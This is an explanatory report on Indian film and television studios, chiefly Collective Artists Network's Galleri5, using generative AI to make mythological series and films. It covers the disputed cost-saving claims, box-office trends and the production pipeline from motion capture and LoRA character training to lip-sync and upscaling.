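# Indian film studios' use of AI to cut production costs

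## The April 2026 report and the market behind it

Indian film and television companies are making films and series with generative AI, software that produces new images, video, sound or text from instructions and examples. Many of these productions retell Hindu sacred stories, a genre the Indian industry calls the mythological. Their makers' main argument for using AI is that it cuts costs. A conventional mythological needs palaces, armies and flying gods, which crews have to build, film or animate by hand. AI can now generate images of them instead. India makes more films than any other country, and its studios face few of the union rules on AI that bind American ones.

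People use the phrase "AI film" loosely. An AI-generated title is a film or series whose images come mostly from generative AI. An AI-assisted title is shot by a crew with actors, and AI does some of the effects, dubbing or editing. The difference affects savings because generating a title removes most of the shoot from the budget, while AI assistance reduces the cost of a few items.

Indian budgets and box-office figures are given in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million). At the early 2026 rate of roughly ₹90 to the dollar, one crore rupees was worth about $110,000.

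### What Reuters reported

On 4 April 2026 the news agency Reuters published a long report on the Indian film industry's turn to AI, available in full in The Business Standard as *AI is rewiring the world's most prolific film industry*. Reuters visited two AI studios, tried moviemaking tools, attended film festivals and interviewed 25 people, including directors, studio heads, executives and people from startups. It found companies using AI to generate whole films, dub films into many languages and change the endings of old titles to sell them again. Dominic Lees, who researches film and AI at the University of Reading, told Reuters that AI filmmaking would shift to India if the country's filmmakers "can deliver".

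This fairly extensive reporting supports the broad finding that Indian companies are investing in AI. There is much less evidence for the savings figures, which come from Rahul Regulapati, head of Galleri5, the AI studio of the talent agency Collective Artists Network. Regulapati told Reuters that AI was cutting production costs to one-fifth of those of traditional filmmaking "in genres such as mythology and fantasy" and that production time was "down to a quarter".

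Reuters gave no budget or schedule for any Galleri5 title and named no conventional film for comparison. The choice of comparison matters because budgets vary widely, even among mythologicals. Variety India's *'Ramayana,' 'Mahavatar Parshuram,' 'Krishnavataram'* gives a reported budget of ₹4,000 crore for the live-action "Ramayana", while India Today puts the animated "Mahavatar Narsimha" at ₹40 crore, including marketing. One-fifth of the "Ramayana" budget is ₹800 crore, twenty times the entire cost of "Mahavatar Narsimha".

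Regulapati put costs at one-fifth, a saving of 80%, and the schedule at one-quarter, a saving of 75%, and he limited the cost figure to certain genres. The two figures are easily merged into "75 to 80 percent cheaper" and attributed to Indian studios in general. Such errors start with headlines and summaries. Munsif Vengattil's report, *How India's film industry is embracing AI*, circulated on a link-sharing site with a summary that said "India's studios" slash production time and cut costs, but mentioned neither the genres nor Regulapati.

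Other figures from the report have also been misreported. Vitrina's *AI Film Production in India*, a guide for companies buying such work, credits Reuters with finding that attendance at one AI-altered re-release was 12 percent higher than at comparable re-releases. Reuters actually reported that the film sold 35% of its available tickets, 12 percentage points more than the 2025 average. In October 2026, the animation veteran Biren Ghose and the technology company VerSe Innovation launched an alliance that they said could cut film and television costs by up to 75%, according to C21Media's *Indian AI alliance claims it could cut film and TV production costs*. This figure is similar to Regulapati's but doesn't confirm it, because it is a forecast by different companies about their own future work.

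The one industry-wide estimate in the Reuters report is far smaller than Regulapati's. The consulting firm EY estimates that AI could lower the costs of Indian media and entertainment companies by 15% over the medium term, and raise their revenue by 10%. Both cost estimates could be right, since EY's covers whole companies and Regulapati's covers only the making of a few types of film.

### Collective, Galleri5 and the "Mahabharat" series

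Collective Artists Network represents Bollywood stars. According to Inc42's *Nikhil Kamath-Backed Collective Artists Network Buys galleri5*, the Mumbai firm also works in influencer marketing and bought Galleri5, an AI platform, for an undisclosed sum. The purchase seems to have had little to do with cinema at first. Collective said it was for personalised storytelling, trendspotting and research, according to Entrepreneur.

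Regulapati founded Galleri5 and now runs it as a film studio in Bengaluru. The Hollywood Reporter India's *The AI Revolution Hollywood is Fearing is Already Here* reports that the studio has a team of more than 50 engineers working on films, web series, micro-dramas and digital avatars of celebrities. The studio's tools run on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Redefining Storytelling with AI-Powered Content Creation*, a promotional page, lists software that generates video, effects and 3D worlds, and automated tools that track shots and post-production.

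The studio's first series was "Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh", a retelling of the ancient epic about a war between two branches of a royal family, the Pandavas and the Kauravas. JioStar (2025), a joint venture of Reliance and Disney, announced a first instalment of 100 episodes, which would launch on its streaming service JioHotstar on 25 October 2025 and on the television channel Star Plus a day later. The series drew millions of views but very poor user ratings.

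Accounts differ on how much of the work AI did. Microsoft calls the series "fully AI-generated", while JioStar called it "AI-powered". The government's Press Information Bureau describes a "Mahabharat" that Collective made with the public broadcaster Prasar Bharati, possibly another version of the same production. The bureau says AI tools enhanced the visuals, recreated large battle scenes and added depth to the characters, which sounds closer to an AI-assisted title.

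In January 2026 Collective announced eight films and series under the label Historyverse. Reuters describes the slate as AI-generated titles about deities, but UNI's *Indian mythology comes alive in collective Artists Network's HistoryVerse slate* also lists titles about Shivaji, a seventeenth-century king, and Swami Samarth, a nineteenth-century holy man.

The label's most prominent cinema project is "Chiranjeevi Hanuman – The Eternal", about the monkey god of the Ramayana, which Collective is making with Abundantia Entertainment. The partners had planned to release it on Hanuman's festival day in spring 2026. Variety India's *Mythological Slates Expand* reported that they then moved it to a date after the live-action "Ramayana" because the music and the edit were unfinished. The film missed its first release date even though AI production supposedly takes a quarter of the usual time, but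 music and editing are not the parts of the work that image generators speed up most.

Galleri5 wants to move into cinema. In October 2026 it brought filmmakers and technology executives together in Hyderabad, and Deccan Chronicle's *Galleri5 NXTinAI* (2026) presented the event as part of a move from television to film.

### Fewer tickets at higher prices

Indian cinemas are earning more than ever but selling fewer tickets than before the pandemic. Reuters, citing the consulting firm Ormax Media, gives 1.03 billion moviegoers in 2019 and 832 million in 2025, a fall of 19%. These figures count cinema visits rather than individual people. Ormax Media's *The Ormax Box Office Report* (2026) lists 832 million "footfalls" at an average ticket price of ₹161, which gives the year's gross of ₹13,395 crore. Reuters puts that record gross at $1.4 billion, while a Deadline headline in Ormax Media's press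 list puts it at $1.48 billion.

Higher ticket prices produced the record box office in 2025. Attendance fell 6% from 2024, while the average ticket price rose 20%, from ₹134 to ₹161. At 2024 prices, the same number of visits would have brought in about ₹11,150 crore, well below the previous record of ₹12,226 crore, set in 2023. The average price rose partly because Hindi and foreign films, which have higher ticket prices, took a larger share of the box office.

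Box-office takings also depend on big hits, though perhaps less than Reuters' phrase "a handful of hits" suggests. Only three films passed ₹500 crore in India in 2025, and the largest, the Hindi film "Dhurandhar", took ₹950 crore, about 7% of the national total. But Ormax Media also counted 37 films above ₹100 crore, up from 22 the year before.

The box-office total has risen again in 2026. By 15 November it had reached ₹13,775 crore, already more than in all of 2025, according to Business Today's *2026 is India's biggest box-office year ever* (2026). Five films accounted for 28% of that, and the sequel to "Dhurandhar" alone for about a tenth. Hindustan Times' *Ramayana, Dhurandhar 2 propel Indian box office past ₹15000 crore in 2026* (2026) counted 1,141 Indian releases in the year to mid-November and also credited a few blockbusters for most of the success. Earnings can be even more concentrated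 in a single month. Four films, two of them from Hollywood, took 81% of the gross for July's releases, according to Ormax Media's *The India Box Office Report* (2026).

It is harder to tell whether more people are going, because Ormax publishes its annual attendance count each January and there is no national figure for 2026 yet. CINA Radio's *PVR INOX sees record Q2* (2026) reported that PVR INOX, the largest cinema chain, had 46.3 million patrons between July and September, 4% more than a year earlier. The chain's average ticket price rose 14% over the same period, to ₹298. That is close to twice the national average for 2025, so PVR INOX's customers are a poor sample of the Indian public. Hindustan Times' *From masses to classes* (2026) found that expensive tickets help explain why poorer viewers left cinemas faster than richer ones, although people of every class have been staying away.

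Total revenue is growing, but producers of films outside the top few cannot count on a share of it, and many people in the industry told Reuters that streaming and changed habits are squeezing production budgets. Cheaper production directly addresses that pressure. Marketing aside, a film that costs one-fifth as much to make can break even on roughly one-fifth of the revenue. It still has to earn that revenue, which is why the choice of mythology matters.

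### Why mythology

Vijay Subramaniam, Collective's founder and chief executive, told The Hollywood Reporter India that the country has too few screens to support a $200 million film. With AI, he said, a director can show the world of Hanuman or the Mahabharata without building entire cities, and if a story of the same scale could be told for $50 million, "everything changes". His hypothetical figure is a quarter of the conventional cost, while Regulapati speaks of a fifth. The producers of "Ramayana" evidently disagree that India can't support a $200 million film, since their reported budget is ₹4,000 crore, or around $440 million.

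Still, Subramaniam is right that AI can replace the most work in films built on spectacle. In one Collective film, Hanuman flies with a mountain in his hand. A crew can't shoot that directly, so it has always required expensive effects or animation, and AI can save far more there than on a drama about two people in a Mumbai flat.

The Ramayana and the Mahabharata are out of copyright, so a studio needs no licence to adapt them, although a modern translation, screenplay or character design can still be protected. Mythology was the fifth most appealing genre in a 2023 survey of regular Hindi cinema-goers, according to Ormax Media's *Mahavatar Narsimha* (2025), but only two Hindi mythologicals had taken more than ₹100 crore since 2022. Ormax's analysts interpreted this as unmet demand. They add that viewers enjoy learning more about stories they already half know, and take pride in it. The director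 Anurag Kashyap, who worries about the spread of AI in Indian film, also sees the commercial appeal, telling Reuters, "Our audience is a sucker for it."

Studios also don't have to license a living person's face to depict a god, because no actor owns the look of Krishna or Durga. A star vehicle needs its star, who costs money and can refuse. Casting a god in live action is also risky, because audiences scrutinise the actor's personal image along with the costume and the depiction of the deity. Ormax Media cites "Adipurush", a live-action Ramayana film, as one that was hurt by such sensitivities. Ormax's analysts argue that animation avoids the casting problem, and the same argument applies to AI-generated characters.

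"Mahavatar Narsimha" grossed more than ₹300 crore, when no Indian animated film before 2025 had grossed more than ₹30 crore. Ormax's analysts credit its solemn, reverent storytelling and say it succeeded in spite of being animated. Animation ranked last among the genres in their survey, with an appeal score of 33%. "Kochadaiiyaan", a 2014 Tamil film made with motion capture (recording actors' movements as 3D data to drive digital characters), cost over ₹100 crore and grossed around ₹30 crore, even with the superstar Rajinikanth in the lead. Devotion may bring people to a format they would otherwise avoid, but devout viewers are also likely to be exacting about how a god looks and moves.

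The shortage of devotional films is also easing. "Hanuman Ansh" took an estimated ₹351 crore in the summer of 2026, according to PVR INOX figures reported by CINA Radio. Ormax Media has since asked whether devotional films can keep up their momentum in cinemas. "Ramayana" followed in November, with Sunny Deol as Hanuman, and Collective's AI-generated Hanuman was due after both.

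## How an AI-generated mythology series is made

"Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh" includes a sequence about Gandhari, a princess who blindfolds herself when she marries a blind king. At Galleri5, a shot in a sequence like this starts as a page of script, then goes through drawings, a recorded performance and a batch of generated clips to become a few seconds of finished video. Collective doesn't seem to have published the full history of any one shot, but the company and visiting reporters have named the main steps, most of which are standard in AI video.

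The company's own list dates from 20 February 2026, when it launched a production platform called Galleri5 AI Studio at a government-backed AI summit in New Delhi. According to Indian Television Dot Com's *Galleri5 launches India’s first AI cinema OS at India AI Summit* (2026), the platform covers production from the script to the final master copy. It combines generative AI, characters built with LoRA (a way to train a model on one face or style using little computing power), shot control, 3D and effects software, lip-sync, upscaling, quality control and delivery. Collective calls it an "orchestration layer", meaning software that moves work through many separate tools. The announcement gave no technical detail and didn't name the video-generation models. "Mahabharat" had been on air for four months before the launch, so its early episodes may have come from a rougher version of the same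 system.

### Script, storyboard and character design

People write the script. Days after the premiere, Subramaniam, Collective's chief executive, said in The Hollywood Reporter India's *Vijay Subramaniam on AI 'Mahabharat'* that working on the series was no different from working on an animated film, with writers, directors, music directors and sketch artists. For the blindfold shot, the writers supply the action and any dialogue, and the director decides what the camera sees. This becomes an entry in a shot list, perhaps a five-second close-up of two hands raising a strip of white cloth.

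A storyboard turns that list into still pictures that set the framing and order of the shots. Sketch artists can draw them, or an image generator can produce them from the script. Microsoft lists AI storyboarding among the functions its cloud supports at Galleri5. Shobu Yarlagadda, who produced the effects-heavy "Baahubali" films, has disputed the idea that AI will do away with expensive visual effects. But he agreed that it speeds up storyboards and concept art and lets a director show an idea to the team at once, as Kumar (2026) reported in *ఏఐ సినిమా... ఫోన్లో చూసి మురిసిపోవడమే*. Banerjee (2025), in *Cinema and AI*, forecast that AI would cut the industry's previsualisation, the making of a rough moving version of a scene, from three or four weeks to less than five days. The forecast named no production that had achieved this.

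Character design starts from the script and the artists' sketches, and should produce a set of reference pictures that show Gandhari from several angles, in different light and with different expressions. The studio needs similar pictures of her costume, the blindfold and the palace. Artists choose and correct these images, and they have to be thorough because an image generator fills any gap in its instructions with whatever was common in its training data.

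The series' best-known mistake, a modern bedside table next to a period bed in the first episode, looks like a gap of this kind. In news24sevenlive's review, *Mahabharat* (2025), the critic also complained that palaces in the wide shots look like ruins, as if the makers had forgotten that the buildings were once new. A plausible technical reason is that photographs of ancient Indian palaces show them after centuries of weathering, so a model trained on such photographs will tend to produce weathered stone unless someone asks for fresh plaster and paint. The critic blamed the lack of a skilled production designer and art director. Costume designers may face a similar change of role. Rick Roy, whom Banerjee interviewed, expects them to move from stitching clothes to teaching AI what to create.

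### Recording a performance

Written instructions are a poor way to direct movement. An instruction such as "She lifts the cloth slowly and hesitates" does not specify how slowly, for how long or with what tilt of the head, so the model has to fill in those details. Collective avoids this problem by using motion capture, according to the Reuters report in The Business Standard. Actors wear suits fitted with sensors, while smartphones record their facial expressions. This produces a frame-by-frame record of where each joint was and how the face moved, but no picture of the character.

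In *AI meets mythology*, Moniz (2025) described "Mahabharat" as having no traditional human actors in its lead roles. That is consistent with motion capture, since a performer can supply Gandhari's gestures without appearing on screen. Reuters described the method six months after the premiere but did not say how many shots used it, so it is unclear how often the series relied on it.

A conventional motion-capture stage is much more elaborate. The one at Annapurna Studios has 64 cameras in two layers, and performers wear suits with more than 60 reflective markers, according to Gulte's *Inside Annapurna’s Motion Capture World*. Suits with their own sensors usually don't need the surrounding cameras, which makes them cheaper and easier to set up, though often less precise. With both methods, the director can choose the camera position after the recording. In The Hollywood Reporter India's *How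 SS Rajamouli Shot a Thrilling ‘Varanasi’ Sequence Using Cutting-Edge Motion-Capture Tech*, Yarlagadda explained that because the system captures the action from every side, a director can later change the framing or camera movement without calling anyone back. For example, the Gandhari close-up could be changed to a view over the king's shoulder.

Reuters reported only that the data goes into "the AI pipeline". A common way to use it is to attach the recorded movement to a plain 3D figure, place the figure in a bare 3D room and produce a simple grey animation. The video-generation model then follows this animation, keeping the performer's movement and timing and the camera path, and adds the look of skin, silk and lamplight.

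Facial expressions are harder to carry over than a raised arm because they depend on very small movements and the model redraws the face it receives. The critic thought the characters' expressions didn't match the emotional weight of the dialogue, though he allowed that the studio might have made the first episodes when its tools were still undeveloped. Once Gandhari puts on her blindfold, the audience can't see her eyes, so her performance depends entirely on her mouth, head and hands.

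### How a model turns noise into a clip

Operators next feed the reference pictures, the guide animation and a written prompt into an AI model, which produces a clip a few seconds long. They compare the results and adjust the inputs.

Most leading video models use diffusion. During training, developers take a very large number of captioned videos and add random noise to them, like the static on an untuned television. The model learns to estimate which part of the picture is noise. To make a new clip, it starts with pure noise, estimates the noise, removes some of it and repeats this, often dozens of times, until a clear picture emerges. The model constructs a new video that resembles its training data, and the prompt steers it towards videos whose captions had similar words. Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment* lists Google's Veo, Kuaishou's Kling, ByteDance's Seedance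 and Runway's Gen-4.5 as diffusion models.

The amount of data is a serious obstacle. Ten seconds of high-definition video at 24 frames a second has 240 frames of about 2.1 million pixels each, with three colour values per pixel, or roughly 1.5 billion numbers in all. Models therefore work on a version of the clip that is compressed in height, width and time, and they expand it at the end. Activant Capital notes that a weak compressor causes blurry frames, jerky motion or flicker, however good the rest of the model is. Compression affects small details most, so a soldier in the back row of an army may be reduced to a handful of values, while a face that fills the screen survives well.

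Clips are short because the model has to keep every moment consistent with every other. In the usual design, it compares each piece of the compressed clip with all the others. Doubling a clip's length doubles the number of pieces and quadruples the comparisons, so the computation needed grows much faster than the running time.

A studio can extend a scene by using the last frames of one clip as the start of the next, but any small error in those frames carries over. If Gandhari's nose is slightly too narrow at the end of the first clip, the model copies the narrow nose into the second and may add another error, so after several extensions she can look like a different woman.

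Faces also change between clips that an operator generates separately. Each run starts from new random noise, so the same prompt gives noticeably different results each time. A prompt such as "a young princess in a red sari" fits millions of possible faces and doesn't specify the one in the previous clip. Operators can often repeat a run exactly by saving the starting noise, but this helps little in a drama because each new camera angle or line of dialogue needs a new prompt, which changes the picture.

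Studios deal with the randomness by generating far more clips than they use. *AI Video Goes Mainstream* reported that the American studio Genre.ai generated 300 to 400 clips in 2025 to get 15 good ones for an advertisement for Kalshi, a prediction market, or one usable clip in every 20 to 27. At that rate, a 20-minute episode made up of 240 five-second shots would need 4,800 to 6,400 clips. A 100-episode series would hardly be feasible at that rate, but Galleri5's own rate could be much better because a recorded performance and a fixed character leave less to chance.

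### LoRA and the 100-episode face

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, deals with the problem of a character's face changing by altering the model itself. Researchers at Microsoft introduced it in 2021 for language models, and makers of AI images and video soon adopted it.

A model stores what it has learned in weights, which are numbers in large tables called matrices. Take one matrix, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, or about 16.8 million. Retraining all of them to recognise Gandhari would be slow and expensive, and could damage the model's general knowledge of how cloth falls or people walk. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction to it:

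W' = W + BA

Here W' is the adapted matrix, and B and A are two narrow matrices. B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it can be added to W. B and A contain only 65,536 numbers each, so training sets 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.8 percent as many.

The 16 is called the rank, and it limits how complicated the correction can be. A condenses the 4,096 numbers entering this part of the model into 16, and B expands those 16 back into 4,096. A rank of 16 would be far too low to train a model from scratch on what people look like, but it can be enough to add one particular person's appearance to a model that can already generate people. A higher rank can capture more detail, but it takes more memory and can make the model copy the training pictures too closely.

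An engineer gathers the approved pictures of Gandhari and captions them with a distinctive name. The training software adds noise to the pictures, runs the model to try to remove it, and adjusts only B and A to reduce the errors. A large model has many matrices, and each one the engineer adapts gets its own B and A. If there were 200 such pairs of the size in this example, they would contain about 26 million numbers and take up only roughly 50 megabytes.

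Operators can load that same file for every shot of Gandhari, from episode 1 to episode 100. Each clip gets her face from the file rather than from the previous clip, so errors don't build up. Different teams can also work on different episodes at the same time, and she will look nearly the same in all of them. Small variations remain because each clip starts from random noise.

A model trained on pictures of a character in only one outfit may reproduce that outfit every time it generates the character. The critic noticed that King Shantanu wears full armour throughout the first episode, even when talking to ministers in his palace, and suspected that the makers had no other way to keep his appearance consistent using early tools. Nobody outside the studio knows whether LoRA was involved, but a narrow set of training pictures would have that effect. Showing two characters in the same shot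 can also be a problem, because adding both corrections to the same weights may blend their features. An epic that follows people from youth to old age also needs several versions of each face.

Training a LoRA addition requires access to a model's weights, or a supplier that will do the training. Many of the best-known video models offer neither. Seedance, for example, is a closed model that runs only on remote computers, according to Hugging Face's *Seedance API*. Since Galleri5 uses LoRA, it probably has at least one open model somewhere in its process. One common arrangement is to make a still picture with an adapted image model, which gets the face right, and then animate it with a separate video model.

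### Lip-sync, upscaling and the edit

If Gandhari speaks, her mouth has to match the soundtrack. Lip-sync software works out which mouth shapes fit the recorded dialogue and redraws the lower part of the face in the generated clip. Studios use closely related software to dub live-action films. Viewers' complaints about "Mahabharat" included bad lip-sync. Even when the timing is right, the result can look odd if the cheeks, jaw and neck don't move with the speech, or if the face stays calm during an angry line.

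The next step is upscaling, which enlarges the model's clip to a resolution suitable for television or cinema. A 720p frame, a common size for AI video, has 921,600 pixels, while a 4K frame has about 8.3 million, nine times as many. The software has to generate the other eight-ninths from what it has learned about skin, hair and cloth. If the added detail varies from frame to frame, the weave of Gandhari's blindfold will seem to shimmer. Few people would notice this on a phone. Kumar's headline suggests that AI cinema is something to admire on a phone, and Yarlagadda was responding to people who had seen impressive short clips on their phones and concluded that blockbusters would soon cost half as much. But Collective has shown a teaser for its Hanuman film on IMAX screens, where upscaling errors are easiest to see.

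Quality control staff then check each finished clip and either pass it or send it back with a note about what is wrong. The platform's automated shot tracking can show staff which version of a clip is the latest, but noticing that a prop has changed is a separate task. About eleven minutes into the first episode, an arrow in King Shantanu's quiver lacks the tail it had seconds earlier. Soon afterwards, the episode cuts to an arrow stuck in a tree, then back to the king, who is still holding his arrow.

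news24sevenlive's critic called these failures of supervision and editing, not of AI. That is only partly fair. The missing tail is a typical generation error, of a kind that can't happen when a crew films a real arrow. But he is right that an attentive editor should have caught it, and the stray shot of the tree is an ordinary editing mistake.

Finally, the editor cuts the approved clips together with the dialogue, music and effects. An editor on a conventional film can only use what the crew shot, so this editor has more freedom in some ways. If the blindfold scene needs another angle, an operator can generate it that afternoon. The new clip has to go through the same checks, though, because it may show a different lamp or a different fold in the sari.

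### The staff and the computers

Subramaniam describes the work as "hardcore engineering, not just prompting". He told The Hollywood Reporter India that the real work lies in character consistency, dialogue delivery and emotion, though people imagine that someone opens ChatGPT and asks for a blue Krishna with a wheel. Asked about the size of the crew on "Mahabharat", he said, "We have close to 130 or 140 people." He then mentioned the Hanuman film and the rest of the Historyverse slate, so the figure may cover the whole studio.

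The series' credits list far fewer people. Banerjee found 15 to 20 names, compared with about 300 for a typical mainstream Indian epic. The credits may list only senior people, or leave out the engineers who build the tools. The series employed either less than half as many people as a conventional epic or about one-fifteenth as many, depending on which figure is right. Neither comparison measures the labour properly, because a film crew may work for a few months and then disband, while studio staff can stay on a 100-episode series for a year or more.

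The claim about engineering is believable. LoRA training and motion capture both take technical skill, and both are used because prompts alone give too little control. But Subramaniam also has a commercial reason to stress the engineering, since Collective is selling its platform to other filmmakers as something they couldn't easily build themselves.

Prompting can also be hard work. *AI Meets Indian Mythology* (Datta, December 2026) describes how a small Indian team with no stated link to Galleri5 made "Kaliyug Rising: The Revenge" in a week with Seedance 2.5. The director, Prataya Saha, wrote the script by hand and said that each 30-second piece took almost seven hours of prompt writing. At that pace, a 20-minute episode would need 40 pieces and about 280 hours of prompt writing. One difficulty was getting a sinister laugh that wasn't a stereotype. An actor could record the laugh on a smartphone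 in a minute, which is a good argument for Collective's hybrid method.

All of this needs a lot of computing power, which Galleri5 gets through Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building and running AI software. Video models run on specialised chips that are expensive to buy and would sit idle between productions, so renting them makes sense for a studio of this size. The Seedance listing on Hugging Face gives a typical wait of about five minutes per clip. If an episode needed 4,800 clips, generating them one at a time would take 400 hours, while running a hundred in parallel would cut that to four.

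Microsoft also benefits from the series. It showed the "Mahabharat" trailer during a keynote at a broadcasting exhibition in Japan in November 2025, according to *Epic scale goes digital as Mahabharat gets an AI-powered global retelling* (2025).

### What changed after October 2025

Video models have improved a lot since the series began. Google released Veo 3.1 on 15 October 2025, ten days before the premiere, according to Magic Hour's *AI video model release tracker (2026)* (2026), so Galleri5 must have made the first episodes with older models. Veo 3.1 produced clips of up to eight seconds and could take up to three reference images. Wong (2026) announced in *Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video* that Google had updated the reference feature in January 2026 to improve consistency. Chinese companies soon went much further.

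The biggest jump came with Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance launched at the end of July with *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). The figures for its predecessor and for Veo's reference images come from The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model*, and those for Alibaba's Wan 3.0 come from Pinggy's *AI video generation* (2026).

| Model | Available | Longest clip in one pass | Reference material |
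|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | October 2025 | 8 seconds | 3 images |
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | Early 2026 | 15 seconds | 12 items |
| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | July 2026 | 30 seconds | 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips |
| Wan 3.0 (Alibaba) | By October 2026 | 30 seconds | 20 items |

Thirty seconds is longer than almost any single shot in a television drama, so one pass can now contain several shots. Seedance 2.0 already generated a sequence of shots and cuts together, which *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* credits with helping to keep characters and scenes consistent. The model can generate the close-up of Gandhari's hands, the wide view of the court and the king's face in one clip, which lets it compare the shots as it generates them.

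With the larger allowance for reference material, a director can supply pictures of Gandhari, the king, the blindfold and the hall at once, along with a recording of the dialogue. Seedance 2.5 also accepts a "clay render", an animation of untextured 3D models that sets the poses, movements and camera angles. Studios use much the same technique to feed motion capture into a model, and it is now a standard feature. The model can also edit a few chosen seconds of a finished clip. In 2025, an operator who wanted to restore the tail of an arrow might have had to regenerate the shot and risk changing everything else in it.

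These features weaken part of Collective's case. When Galleri5 launched its platform in February 2026, Regulapati said that cinema needs precision, repeatability and control, and that "off-the-shelf AI doesn't solve that." Five months later, an off-the-shelf model offered a fair amount of all three, and by December Saha's small team was using it to make a film in a week.

A studio with its own system still has an advantage when making a long series, because commercial models can be withdrawn. OpenAI shut down its Sora video tool in March 2026, and Google closed its direct preview access to Veo 3.1 in October, a year after release, although other services may still offer it. A LoRA file works only with the model it was trained for or a closely related one. A studio that keeps its own copy of an open model can keep generating the same Gandhari as long as it likes, while one that depends on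 a hosted model may have to match her face again halfway through the story.

It is still unclear whether Seedance 2.5 can generate 4K video without upscaling. The Next Web reported in June that it would, but ByteDance's launch post a month later didn't mention 4K, and the reseller's listing on Hugging Face offers only 480p and 720p. Pinggy says another model, Kling 3.0, generates true 4K in clips of up to 15 seconds. A studio may therefore have to choose between longer clips and higher resolution.

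Crowds and fights remain difficult to generate, which is a problem for adaptations of the Mahabharata, whose story builds up to an eighteen-day war. ByteDance acknowledges that Seedance 2.5 needs to make complex motion more physically plausible and scenes with several interacting subjects more stable. When two wrestlers grip each other, the model has to keep track of which arm belongs to whom while each body hides parts of the other. In a battle it has to do that for hundreds of people, most of them so small on screen that compression degrades them. A studio can get around the problem by generating soldiers in small groups and combining them with ordinary effects software, but that brings back some of the manual work that AI was supposed to remove.

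## How much money and time AI saves

Collective's executives have given at least three figures for how much AI cuts production costs. Days after "Mahabharat" opened in October 2025, Subramaniam said that the cost of producing a title "on the ground" falls to "close to one hundredth", according to The Hollywood Reporter India. In April 2026, Regulapati told Reuters that costs were down to one-fifth in genres such as mythology and fantasy. NiftyTrader, an Indian stock-market site, reported that Subramaniam put the cut at 60–70% that same month.

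The 60–70% cut has the weakest support. NiftyTrader doesn't say where Subramaniam gave the figure, and describes it both as a saving AI has already made and as a target.

Subramaniam also said that "Mahabharat" would otherwise have cost ₹150–200 crore "with these visuals". The three claims imply very different budgets when applied to that sum.

| Claim | Compared with | Cost left | Implied cost of the series |
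|---|---|---|---|
| Subramaniam, 2025 | Production "on the ground" | About 1% | ₹1.5–2 crore |
| Regulapati, April 2026 | Traditional filmmaking in mythology and fantasy | 20% | ₹30–40 crore |
| Subramaniam, according to NiftyTrader | Unclear | 30–40% | ₹45–80 crore |

The claims in the table conflict less than they seem to, because "on the ground" presumably means only the shoot, with its sets, locations, costumes, crew and equipment. Suppose those items made up 81% of a conventional budget, and AI cut their cost to one hundredth while everything else cost the same. The new total would be 0.81 × 0.01 + 0.19, or about 0.2 of the original budget, which is Regulapati's one-fifth. If the shoot made up 61–71% of the budget, the overall saving would be 60–70%. This arithmetic overstates the savings because it leaves out the cost of the engineers and computers that replace the shoot.

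No Galleri5 title appears to have a public, audited budget. In November 2025, exchange4media's *High Costs, Long Timelines* reported that Indian producers weren't disclosing the cost of their AI projects because of contracts with their technology partners. Subramaniam also wouldn't "get into the commerce" of the "Mahabharat" that Collective made, though he gave a price for the version it didn't make.

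A year later he was playing down the savings. In an interview reported in Patrika's *दर्शक AI नहीं, कहानी और किरदार देखने आते हैं* (2026), he said AI can make work more efficient but doesn't automatically make content cheaper, because a successful show still needs good writers, directors, performers and infrastructure. He added that live action, animation and AI production have different cost structures, so their costs aren't directly comparable. That objection is fair, and it applies to his own 2025 figures. He may also have had a commercial reason to change his emphasis. Collective makes shows for broadcasters, and a broadcaster that believes a show cost one-fifth as much to make may reduce its offer in proportion.

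### The price of a conventional "Mahabharat"

Subramaniam's ₹150–200 crore is a believable price for a television epic. JioStar announced 100 episodes, so each would cost ₹1.5–2 crore. Ramanand Sagar's television serial "Ramayan", which began in 1987, cost ₹9 lakh per episode, according to Business Today's *From ₹9 lakh per episode to ₹4,000 crore* (2026). Indian consumer prices have risen very roughly thirteenfold since then, so that would be about ₹1.2 crore today.

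Kumar (2026), in *₹72 Crore Spent On Baahubali’s Costliest Unreleased Show?*, tentatively puts the cost of "Baahubali: Before The Beginning", a Netflix series that never came out, at ₹72 crore. NiftyTrader says large conventional mythological films cost ₹250 crore or more.

The episode count is a weak point in this check because the second season has only 25 episodes, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Mahabharat Ek Dharm Yudh Trailer* (2026). If Subramaniam meant a season that long, his conventional version would have cost ₹6–8 crore per episode, far more than ordinary Indian television.

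A bigger difficulty is that probably nobody would have paid for the conventional version. Subramaniam himself called spending ₹500–600 crore to show India's history on screen a "fundamentally broken economic model". The makers of another project, "Maharaja in Denims", dropped a live-action version because recreating the historical settings would have cost too much, exchange4media reported. It adapts Khushwant Singh's novel about a Chandigarh teenager who believes he was once Maharaja Ranjit Singh, the ruler of the Sikh empire. Twenty21 Studios and the AI company Intelliflicks are now making it without sets, actors or cameras.

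AI doesn't save producers money in the ordinary sense on a film they wouldn't have made without it. They spend less than a live-action version would cost, but they would otherwise have spent almost nothing, and they have to earn the money back. Sushant Sreeram, a JioStar executive, described the benefit in similar terms when he told Moniz that AI lets the company "expand visual ambition without being limited by scale".

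A broadcaster's realistic alternative to an AI-generated "Mahabharat" was probably a cheaper studio-shot serial or a different show. JioStar could judge much better whether AI saved it money by comparing costs with that alternative, but neither company seems to have published such a comparison.

Comparing AI-generated films with star-led films can also credit AI with savings that come from not hiring a star. Industry insiders told exchange4media that a high-quality mythological film with a major star costs ₹150–400 crore. An AI-generated Hanuman film has no star, so part of the difference is the star's fee, much of which producers could also save by casting an unknown actor. Pep Figueiredo, a former executive at the streaming service SonyLIV, counts the savings from not hiring stars among AI's benefits, including what producers save on actors' "tantrums and entourage costs".

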